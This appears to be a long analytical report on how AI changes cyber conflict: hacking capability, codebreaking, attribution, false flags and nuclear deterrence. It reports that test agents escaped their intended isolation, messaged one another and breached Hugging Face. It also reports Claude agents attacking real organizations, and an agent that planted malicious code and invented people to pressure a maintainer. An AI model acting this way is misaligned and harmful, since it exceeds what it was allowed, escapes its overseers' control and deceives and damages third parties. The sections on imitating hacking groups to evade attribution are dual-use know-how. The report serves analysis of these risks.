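A typical run took longer, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A government could buy a thousand GPT-6.2 Astra runs for about $168,000, a trivial sum for a defense budget. The models also did things AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges, such as forming hypotheses about how a service worked, designing experiments to test them, and building their own tools.

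The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond, and it lacked some recent software updates. A setup mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the result is weak evidence of how well they can get in from outside. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

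OpenAI reached a similar judgment about its own model before AISI published. On September 1 it announced that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). These restrictions matter for criminals and small states, but would matter much less to a government that had its own frontier model or stole one.

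### When test agents attacked real systems

AI agents have also broken into real organizations without their developer intending it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards on a very hard set of hacking problems, in an environment meant to have no internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found a way online, left messages for one another, and searched other companies' systems for answers. They used leaked passwords and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and ran code on dozens of its servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal research model did most of this, and that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behavior.

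The agents were unusually persistent because some of the problems may have had no solution. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed with one another. The agents were also hard to notice. One team at OpenAI had seen some of the messages in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know about them. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

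Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models got into the systems of three organizations. SecurityWeek later reported a fourth incident. In these cases, Anthropic had told the agents that they had no internet access, but its testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the agents didn't have to break out of it. For much of the time, they treated real systems as part of the exercise. They used only basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. One agent scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusions.

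AISI also had an incident that month, described in its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents with internet access acted against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The Hugging Face incident is the strongest evidence of what AI can already do in an attack, since the agents found and exploited new flaws in a working company's defenses. The Anthropic incidents mainly show that some real networks are so weak that an attacker barely needs a frontier model. An agent that attacks without orders would also make it harder for a government to trace an attack to anyone who intended it.

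### Stealing, waiting and breaking

Getting into a network is often enough for espionage. A spy can wait months for an opening and needs to succeed only once, as Chinese hackers did when they stole the personnel files of American government employees in a breach disclosed in 2015. The 2025 campaign was also espionage. AI is well suited to spying because an AI agent can work on many targets at once and read everything it steals.

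A state may also break into networks long before it intends to disrupt them. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies noted that the choice of targets made little sense for espionage, and concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt essential services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement.

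Volt Typhoon seems to have managed this without much help from AI. But access can stop working when owners replace equipment or change passwords, so intruders have to keep checking it. AI agents could do that across far more networks than a human team could. Defenders can also use agents to hunt for intruders who have been quiet for years, and finding a group in one network can expose it in others.

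Disruption is harder because it has to work at a particular time. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of cyberattacks in war and finds that they have helped only when the attacker was already much stronger. For example, Caracas briefly lost power as American forces entered Venezuela, but special operations troops decided the outcome. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyberattacks on communications and energy were limited and the Ukrainians recovered quickly.

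Lasting physical damage is harder still to cause. Industrial equipment differs between plants, so attackers need to know how their target works, and they can seldom rehearse on it. Many machines have safety devices that don't depend on the network, and operators can take over by hand. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within about six hours by closing the breakers by hand at the substations. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon widely attributed to the United States and Israel, did destroy Iranian centrifuges, but it took years of preparation against one type of machine, and Iran replaced the ones it lost.

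The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that a cyberattack's speed, intensity and control trade off against one another. An attacker who hurries usually does less damage or loses control of the effects. Bahrami and colleagues think AI could loosen this constraint, which they attribute largely to the limits of human teams. They propose comparing how fast attackers can break things with how fast defenders can restore them.

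If attackers shut down 10 facilities a day and each takes two days to restore, about 20 will be down on average. If AI lets the attackers shut down 100 a day, about 200 will be down, unless repairs also speed up. An outage that is easy to reverse at one facility could then last for weeks across a country.

This is plausible, but a high rate of attack is hard to sustain. After the first wave, operators would disconnect systems and block the methods that had worked, so each new attack would probably need a new weakness. Bahrami and colleagues present a concept with case studies but do not test it, and Bahrami works for Dreadnode, a company that builds AI for offensive hacking. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower shows that a model can reach industrial controls in a small simulation. There is no public evidence of AI destroying equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as a large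 power transformer. An attack that could do this reliably would be far more serious than one that switches equipment off.

A short outage could still matter in a war. If ports and railways stopped working for three days while the United States was trying to move forces toward Taiwan, China might gain more than it would from permanent damage a month later. If the systems that warn of a nuclear attack failed for a few minutes, that could be worse than either.

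### AI and codebreaking

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check that a message or software update comes from the sender it names. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A much faster way to solve one of them could let an attacker break into many systems without finding a separate flaw in each.

AI began producing such methods in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two findings from July by Mythos Preview: a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The HAWK work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither finding affected any system in use.

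Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. The companies will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid.

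The companies haven't broken this encryption, but they now believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused. An AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), cites a New York Times report that the request came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American codebreaking agency. The December 5 statement announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP read this argument as a sign that the tests were continuing.

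A state that had such a method to itself could read encrypted messages it had stored years earlier. The NSA warned on December 2 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Old messages could reveal how a government makes decisions, who its agents are and what it thinks its own forces can do. If the method also worked on digital signatures, the state could disguise malicious software as a genuine update and get into networks that had no other flaw.

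A state that broke a rival's codes would have to keep its success secret, because the rival would change them as soon as it suspected anything. In the Second World War, Britain sometimes sent out reconnaissance planes so that the Germans would think a plane, and not a decoded message, had given away their ships. A codebreaking lead is therefore more useful for preparing a war or negotiating than for threatening anyone. It also wouldn't give access to everything, because governments protect some of their most sensitive systems with separate codes or keep them off public networks, and a codebreaker still has to intercept a message before reading it.

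Such a lead may not last long. Two American companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a Chinese laboratory with comparable models could find them too. Replacing the vulnerable cryptography would protect new messages, but not those an adversary had already recorded. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace theirs in the first half of 2027, while American and British officials had been working toward the start of 2031. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the move to new algorithms is already under way and researchers can test them before everyone depends on them. His argument is strongest if the AI results become public. If a government found a flaw in one of the new standards and kept it secret, the rest of the world would be moving to a system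 that the government could read.

### Who gets to the flaws first

A model that can find a flaw can usually help to fix it. During a two-week exercise, AISI had several frontier models search a copy of its research platform for mistakes, and its engineers fixed several real ones. In a RAND report on AI and warfare, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat cyber offense against cyber defense as one of four contests that AI could reshape.

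Attackers have an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to cover all of them. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them exploit it before everyone has installed the update. Haigh now advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, but many can't. A hospital may depend on a device whose manufacturer no longer updates it, and a water company may not be able to restart a control system whenever it likes.

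Defenders have advantages of their own. They can search their own source code for flaws before anyone else sees it. They can also redesign a network, while an intruder has to work with it as it is and stay undetected through several stages of an attack. Flaws also become harder to find as defenders fix them, at least in software that doesn't change much. In the long run, AI could well favour defenders of well-maintained systems. The next few years look worse for defenders, because attackers can use a new model on the day they get it, whereas repairing old networks takes money and staff.

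The companies that build the models share this worry. In an August 2026 open letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). More hopefully, the letter also calls this period "the defenders' window" for fixing weaknesses built up over years, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some signatories sell both the models and the defenses. But the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies gave a similar warning in June, as The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* reports.

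Restricting the best models protects people only if it hinders attackers more than defenders. When the US government restricted Anthropic's most advanced model in June, more than 40 security experts signed a letter objecting that the restriction had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Giving defenders early access while keeping a model from the public partly avoids this problem, but small utilities and hospitals are unlikely to get it.

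### What a six-month lead would be worth

AISI's trend up to February 2026 implies that a six-month lead lets a model complete tasks about 2.4 times as long. On a particular network, that could be the difference between always failing and always succeeding. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was in use by July 2026, never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced less than two months later, solved it every time.

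The value of the lead also depends on how long repairs take. Suppose one country gets a powerful model *L* months before its rival, and each needs *T* months with the model to find and fix the worst flaws in its own systems. The rival is then exposed to attack for *L* + *T* months, and the leader for *T* − *L* months, or not at all if *T* is shorter than *L*. With a six-month lead and two months of repairs, the rival is exposed for eight months and the leader is not exposed. If repairs take nine months, the rival is exposed for 15 months and the leader for three.

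A lead in AI would be less useful in practice than it looks, because the rival can start fixing flaws before it has an equally good model. American and Chinese networks share a lot of software, and when an American company repairs a flaw for its customers, Chinese users can often install the same update. The US government therefore has to choose between fixing a flaw at home and saving it for use abroad. The rival could also steal the model, or wait for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to catch up. AISI found in 2025 that these were six to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, though AISI doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview.

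For a six-month lead to decide a war, the leader would need to get into the rival's key networks, keep its methods secret until it used them, and have forces ready to exploit the disruption before the rival recovered. It would also need to be fairly sure the attack would work, which is hard to know without testing it on the rival's own systems and risking discovery. A state hoping to win a surprise attack within a few days might accept that uncertainty, but a state hoping to force concessions with cyberattacks alone would have much less reason to accept it.

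A lead in AI also doesn't remove an opponent who has already broken in. If China still has the kind of access Volt Typhoon built up, it could use that access to retaliate even if its models were far behind, so an American government would want to remove intruders from its own utilities before relying on a lead. Each government seems to fear what the other could do with advanced AI. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* describes American fears of a Chinese system as capable as Mythos and private anxiety in Beijing about Mythos. These fears help explain why Washington wanted to discuss AI-directed attacks at the September summit.

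## Can AI make a cyberattack untraceable?

AI can make a cyberattack harder to trace, but it probably can't make one untraceable for a government with good spies. It helps attackers hide or forge many of the clues they leave in software and networks, but it helps much less with hiding who gave the order or who had a reason to attack. In a crisis, though, a government may have to act before its spies have anything to report, relying only on the kinds of evidence AI can forge.

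### How investigators identify an attacker

Attribution means working out who carried out a cyberattack and how certain that conclusion is. Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that it is a matter of degree and involves politics as well as computer science, though many people treat it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. Technical analysts study how the intruders got in and what they did. Other analysts add intelligence and knowledge of world affairs to work out what kind of organization could be responsible. Senior officials then judge who did it and why, and decide whether to say so in public. Certainty tends to fall along the way because log files rarely show why someone got in, even though they can show how.

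The technical clues to an attacker's identity include the servers they used, code they had used before, and their language and habits. When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in 2014, prosecutors noted that the hackers' systems went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends, Shanghai time. The skill an attack required is also a clue. Very few governments could have built Stuxnet, because its makers needed centrifuges like Iran's to test it on.

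The best evidence often comes from outside the network. In the late 1990s, hackers stole files from the Pentagon, NASA and other American agencies. Investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old satellite photographs for new communications equipment on suspect buildings. They eventually blamed the Russian government with reasonable confidence. In another case, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker's online nickname to a personal photo album, and the photos led to a Chinese military headquarters in Shanghai.

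Governments also decide how much to spend on an investigation and when the evidence is good enough to act on. Rid and Buchanan call attribution "what states make of it" for this reason. Officials who already suspect a country may treat weak evidence as proof that it was responsible.

In December 2026, US officials told the New York Times that hackers linked to China were probably behind breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The hackers reportedly used Artex, a tool that automates intrusions with AI agents. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer as a defensive tool, and copies are still circulating, so its use is weak evidence against any particular country. To identify the hackers, investigators relied partly on the hours when they were active and the networks they chose (LB.ua,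 2026, *NYT*). The security firm SpyCloud also studied a server that the hackers appeared to have rented.

Officials had suspected China since November and became more confident over the following weeks. They spoke anonymously, the FBI declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy denied the accusation, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. AI didn't stop officials from attributing the breach to China, but the public evidence is thin, and Rid and Buchanan warn that hackers can easily fake their working hours.

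### The clues that AI weakens

Clumsy language used to give some attackers away. Cristin Flynn-Goodwin, a former Microsoft security expert, expects AI to remove the spelling errors and odd phrasing that made fraudulent emails suspicious, according to MyNorthwest's *Sci-fi meets espionage as cyber criminals use a popular AI platform*. A language model can also write code comments in the language of whichever country its user wants to implicate. An AI agent can work around the clock or keep another country's office hours.

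Reused code is also becoming a less reliable clue to who carried out an attack. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* describes a Russian-linked campaign against more than 20 organizations in which AI agents kept rewriting malicious software until security systems stopped catching it. The aim was to avoid detection, but software that changes this often is also harder to match with earlier attacks. Anthropic still identified the campaign.

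AI makes the skill shown in an attack a poorer guide to who carried it out. Fakti.bg's *Chinese Hackers Suspected of Breaches at CIA and FBI* reports an FBI warning that Artex lets people with limited technical ability run complex operations against many targets at once. One person using Claude and GPT-4.1 broke into several Mexican government bodies. A few years ago, investigators might reasonably have attributed an operation of that size to a team.

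Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether AI can imitate known hackers in *Synthetic APTs*. They told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to behave like one of five known hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea. In 20 experiments, the agents attacked two simulated networks, each with an AI defender. On the weaker network, all 10 attacks succeeded, and between 55 and 80 percent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the public profile of the group they were imitating. On the other network, which had strong internal barriers, the attackers made almost no progress.

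All the agents began by scanning the network and guessing passwords, whichever group they were imitating. So if many attackers use similar agents, an investigator who sees only the start of an attack may have little evidence to tell those attackers apart. If the attack goes further, the investigator may find the habits of a group that had nothing to do with it. Balassone and colleagues conclude that almost anyone with access to a good model could frame a known state group.

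That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiments. Many hacking groups share techniques, so a 70 percent match doesn't mean that an experienced analyst would be right, or wrong, about the group 70 percent of the time. The agents didn't imitate the groups' custom software, phishing or efforts to destroy evidence, which analysts also look for. All the attacks used one model and one set of tools, and many of the researchers work for a company that supplies AI for cybersecurity. The study is good evidence that AI can copy a published list of habits, but it would be much harder to copy everything an intelligence agency knows about a group, since the agency doesn't publish it.

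### The clues that remain

Attackers who use AI still need servers, and renting one can leave a payment or registration record. Their choice of targets can also suggest a motive. A group that ignores credit card data and reads only files about Taiwan's air defenses is probably not a criminal gang. AI also doesn't stop an official from discussing an attack on a tapped phone or a spy from copying the order, although a government that uses fewer people to run its attacks has fewer who might expose it.

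AI also helps investigators. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) found that language models show promise at matching code to the person who wrote it. If a model wrote the code, investigators may be able to tell which one. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a classifier that told apart code from closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with more than 97 percent accuracy. But knowing that a hacker used GPT-4.1 rules out very few people, and an attacker could try to hide which model wrote the code by having a second model rewrite it.

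Speed can also make an attacker easier to detect. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that specializes in offensive hacking, told Nextgov/FCW that hackers who move very fast with tools like Artex give up stealth, as Constantin reports. In the experiments by Balassone and colleagues, defenders mostly noticed the agents because of their noisy scanning and password guessing.

### Whose model the attacker uses

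The biggest new clue to an attacker's identity is the record kept by the company that runs the AI model. An AI agent using a model hosted by a company sends that company a request at almost every step, and the company can link those requests to an account. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign only because it ran on Anthropic's own platform.

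An AI-driven attack is hard to trace because the victim sees the intrusion but doesn't know which model was behind it, while the company running the model has the records but may not know which of its millions of sessions to check. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't tell from the traffic that the agents attacking it in July 2026 were OpenAI's. The two companies established this only when they put their findings together.

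In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to trace an AI agent to the account running it. An authority such as the police puts distinctive material where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference number on a web page. It then asks model companies to search their logs for that material within a narrow period. A match identifies the account. A careful attacker could filter out unusual numbers, so the researchers also developed markers made from information the agent needs for its task. The attacker can't remove these without making the agent worse at that task.

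Finding the account used in an attack may not identify the attacker, because accounts can be opened under false names. Anthropic found that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, so a state could certainly open a few. But Anthropic traced those accounts to the laboratories, which suggests that false names offer little protection when the pattern of use is distinctive.

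Provider records don't help if attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, because no company logs what they do. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking, describes China's open-weight models as "running well beyond anyone's oversight" in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*. The same problem arises when a state's intelligence service has its own model, and a Chinese company would be unlikely to search its logs for American investigators. Provider records are therefore more useful against criminals, small states and careless intelligence services than against a major power preparing for war.

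### What forged evidence does to confidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much forgery matters. Investigators start with the odds that a rival is responsible, based on motive and circumstances. They then multiply these by the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the traces would be if the rival did it than if someone else did:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(traces | rival) / P(traces | someone else)

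Suppose analysts start with odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent, that the rival carried out the attack. They then find tools and habits typical of the rival's hackers, which they would expect to find in 80 percent of the rival's attacks but only 8 percent of attacks by others. These traces are ten times more likely if the rival is guilty, so the odds rise to 30 to 1, or about 97 percent.

Now suppose AI makes imitation easier, so that 40 percent of attacks by others would leave the same traces. The traces are then only twice as likely if the rival is guilty, and confidence rises to about 86 percent. If attacks by others carry forged traces as often as the rival's attacks carry real ones, the traces are worthless as evidence and confidence stays at 75 percent.

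| Other people's attacks with the same traces | Likelihood ratio | Final odds | Confidence | Chance of blaming the wrong party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | 10 | 30 to 1 | 97 percent | 1 in 31 |
| 40 percent | 2 | 6 to 1 | 86 percent | 1 in 7 |
| 80 percent | 1 | 3 to 1 | 75 percent | 1 in 4 |

Several weak clues can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Three independent clues with a ratio of two each would multiply the odds by eight, from 3:1 to 24:1, or 96 percent. If one instruction to an AI agent could produce all three, they are worth little more than one clue, and an analyst who multiplies their ratios will be far too confident.

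Good intelligence can make up for weak technical evidence. Suppose the government also intercepts a conversation that is 20 times more likely to occur if the rival is guilty than if it is innocent. The government's confidence then rises to about 98 percent, even if the technical traces are worthless. But publishing the conversation could expose the source, so a government might be confident of the rival's guilt but unable to persuade its allies.

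The starting odds are probably the least reliable number. Someone who wanted to frame China would attack when China had an obvious motive, such as during a crisis over Taiwan, and officials who forget this will start out too sure that China was responsible.

### How sure a government needs to be

The confidence a government needs before retaliating depends on how it plans to retaliate. If it simply weighs expected harm against expected benefit, it should retaliate only if the odds of guilt are greater than the harm of punishing the wrong country divided by the benefit of punishing the right one. If punishing an innocent country with sanctions would do twice as much harm as punishing the guilty one would do good, odds of 3 to 1 are enough. If a mistaken missile strike on a nuclear power would do 100 times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the government needs odds greater than 100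 to 1, or more than 99 percent confidence, so 30 to 1 is too low.

By this reasoning, easy forgery should rule out a military response based on technical traces alone, though not sanctions. Leaders may not reason this way after an attack that has killed people, especially if they think doing nothing would invite another. They may also have very little time, while better intelligence may take weeks to arrive. Rid and Buchanan note that attribution gets worse when investigators must hurry, and that political events can move faster than an investigation.

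International law doesn't provide a number either. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the manual, tracing an operation to a government's own computers is usually not enough to attribute it to that government, because someone else may have broken into those computers.

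### Deterrence and false flags

Deterrence by punishment depends on attackers expecting the victim to identify them and respond. If AI lowers the victim's confidence about who attacked from 97 to 86 percent, some responses that would have been reasonable become too risky, which an attacker can exploit. In summarizing Karl Mueller's chapter on preventing attacks against AI projects, the editors' introduction to the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) notes that covert attacks undermine this kind of deterrence.

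An attacker can't be sure it will stay unidentified, because it doesn't know which of its own officials the victim is spying on, and evidence can surface years later. Deterrence can also be weak even when attackers are identified. Rid and Buchanan worried that states would stop fearing exposure if those caught faced no consequences, a problem that has little to do with AI.

A false-flag attack, in which the attacker poses as someone else, is more dangerous than an anonymous one because it gives the victim someone to retaliate against. In 2018 Russian military hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained traces copied from North Korean hackers. Researchers at Kaspersky, a security company, noticed that one of the traces didn't fit the rest of the code. Such deception used to take a lot of expertise, according to Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security, quoted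 in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*. AI could make it easier and help attackers catch mistakes like the one Kaspersky found.

A third party would still find it hard to start a war between the United States and China. It would need to cause enough damage to provoke a response, copy the clues that intelligence agencies keep secret, and hope that neither government had a source who knew the truth. It would be more likely to succeed in making an existing crisis worse, when both governments already expected an attack.

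Governments can also suspect a foreign power when nobody has tried to frame one. When Australia's online census crashed in 2016, people speculated about a sophisticated foreign operation. After months of work, investigators found an amateur attack on a badly built system, according to Lawfare.

### When an agent exceeds its orders

Investigators normally attribute a cyberattack to an organization and assume that somebody there decided to attack. Autonomous agents make that assumption less safe, as the incidents of July 2026 showed. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* therefore separates three questions, each of which needs its own answer: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Public evidence can't show who commanded Chinese operations, because no public record describes the chain of command. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*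 (2026) adds that the laws of war assume a human operator.

Uncertainty about whether an agent was following orders also reduces confidence that a government ordered the attack. If Washington is 97 percent sure that an agent was China's, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a Chinese agent was following orders, it should be only about 78 percent sure that Beijing ordered the attack. Perfect tracing would raise that figure only to 80 percent.

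Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warns that an agent could also fall under someone else's control. Leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The agent's owner could share the agent's logs to prove that the attack was an accident, but doing so might reveal how the owner's best cyberweapon works. A government that attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. If victims refused to accept that excuse, governments would have a strong reason to control their agents, but a real accident would be more likely to start a war.

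### Can deniability prevent a war?

Deniability can also help governments avoid fighting. If an attack is secret or the culprit is officially unknown, the victim's leaders face less public pressure to respond, and the attacker can stop without admitting anything. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American officials knew and kept quiet, partly because they feared publicity would create pressure to widen the war.

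President Trump's response to the Artex breaches is only weak evidence that deniability itself prevents escalation. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* quotes him as saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us." He didn't express doubt about who was responsible, and he treated the breaches as ordinary spying, which governments usually tolerate even when they know who did it.

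The Korean example depends on the attacks being deniable but not untraceable. Both governments knew what was happening, and each could judge how far the other was willing to go. If AI makes an attack truly untraceable, the victim's leaders won't know who attacked them or how far the attacker is willing to go. They can still choose to do nothing, but they can't quietly warn the right government, and they may blame the wrong one.

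Secrecy also works better for some attacks than others. Leaders can ignore stolen files much more easily than a blackout that affects millions of people. If leaders didn't know who caused the blackout, the public might blame the most obvious enemy.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, accept that deniability may limit escalation in wars that great powers fight through smaller allies. They also argue that the great powers avoided direct war during the Cold War partly because leaders had hours to decide and could talk to one another. AI could shorten that time, and autonomous weapons could make it harder for a great power to distance itself from what its allies do. This argument is based on historical judgment rather than measurement, but it is plausible for cyberattacks too, since automated defenses may respond before any official can decide to ignore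 the attack.

Even if deniability makes each attack less likely to escalate, it may make attacks more common. If it halved each attack's chance of leading to war but tripled the number of attacks, the overall risk of war would rise by about half. Nobody has good estimates of either effect. Deniability seems most likely to help with espionage and minor disruption, and least likely to help with an attack on a power grid or a missile warning system, where the victim would have to respond before knowing who was responsible.

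## Could an AI lead take away a rival's nuclear deterrent?

A large AI lead could make a rival's nuclear weapons easier to find and destroy, but it probably couldn't give an attacker good reason to expect no retaliation. China has more to fear than Russia or the United States because it has far fewer warheads, keeps nearly all of them apart from its missiles, and has noisy submarines that are sometimes all in port. China can do a lot to reduce these weaknesses, but some of the steps it might take would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

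### What an attacker would have to destroy

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. They rely heavily on satellite images because China has never published the size of its arsenal. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but American forecasts of Chinese growth have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 warheads by 1994, yet the Pentagon's estimate of the stockpile in 2020 was still in the low 200s.

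The United States and Russia have several times as many warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) separates the warheads a country's armed forces could use from the smaller number already on missiles or at air bases. The same team has since updated the tally for 2026.

| | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads available to the armed forces | 620 | 4,400 | 3,700 |
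| Warheads on missiles or at air bases | Perhaps 34 | 1,796 | 1,770 |
| Intercontinental missiles in silos | More than 100 in 320 new silos, plus older ones | About 126 | 400 |
| Intercontinental missile launchers on trucks | Roughly 100 | 198 | None |
| Missile submarines | 6 | 13 | 14 |

The Russian launcher figures come from *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). *Current status*, a separate count from January 2026, gives the same figures for trucks and submarines but lists 14 fewer missiles in silos. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces* that estimates for Russia and the United States have become harder to check since February 2026, when the New START treaty, which had provided official data, expired without a replacement.

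Silos protect missiles because they are built of thick concrete and there are many of them. An attacker knows where they are but needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. China has built its 320 new silos about three kilometers apart, so each needs its own warhead. Aiming two at each silo would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has ready. Many of the silos may be empty, but an attacker that couldn't tell which would have to hit them all. A missile in a silo can also launch before the incoming warhead arrives.

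A missile that survives an attack also has to work. In early 2024 American intelligence reported that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that would not open properly. Satellite images from that spring showed covers over more than 30 silos, and Kristensen and colleagues think crews were repairing or replacing the lids.

Trucks protect the missiles they carry by moving and hiding. China's trucks hide partly in tunnels spread across mountain ranges. Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some of these missiles. But in peacetime the trucks usually stay in their garrisons, where an attacker can find them.

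A submarine is safe as long as nobody knows where it is. China usually has at least one missile submarine at sea, but on March 8, 2026 satellites photographed all six in port or at the shipyard. The early boats of this class are about a hundred times louder than the quietest American or Russian ones. China would probably want to protect its submarines in the South China Sea, but their newest missiles can't reach the continental United States from there. Attacking American submarines would be much riskier. In 2024 they carried roughly 970 warheads, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, or about 70 for each boat in the fleet. If China destroyed all but one of those at sea, the remaining submarine could still devastate China's largest cities.

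### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker has to destroy *N* weapons and has the same chance, *p*, of destroying each one. Suppose too that the outcomes are independent, so that missing one weapon doesn't make it any likelier to miss another. On average *N* × (1 − *p*) weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, or *p*ᴺ. For 100 weapons:

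| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 95 percent | 5 | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |

Destroying 95 percent of an enemy's nuclear weapons would be an extraordinary military success, but it would almost certainly leave the enemy able to destroy several cities. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying every weapon, the attacker must fail no more than about once in a thousand attempts.

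Firing more weapons helps only with some kinds of failure. If a warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, two warheads that fail independently have a 99 percent chance. But if the attacker can find only 95 percent of the trucks, extra warheads can't raise its chance of destroying any given truck above 95 percent.

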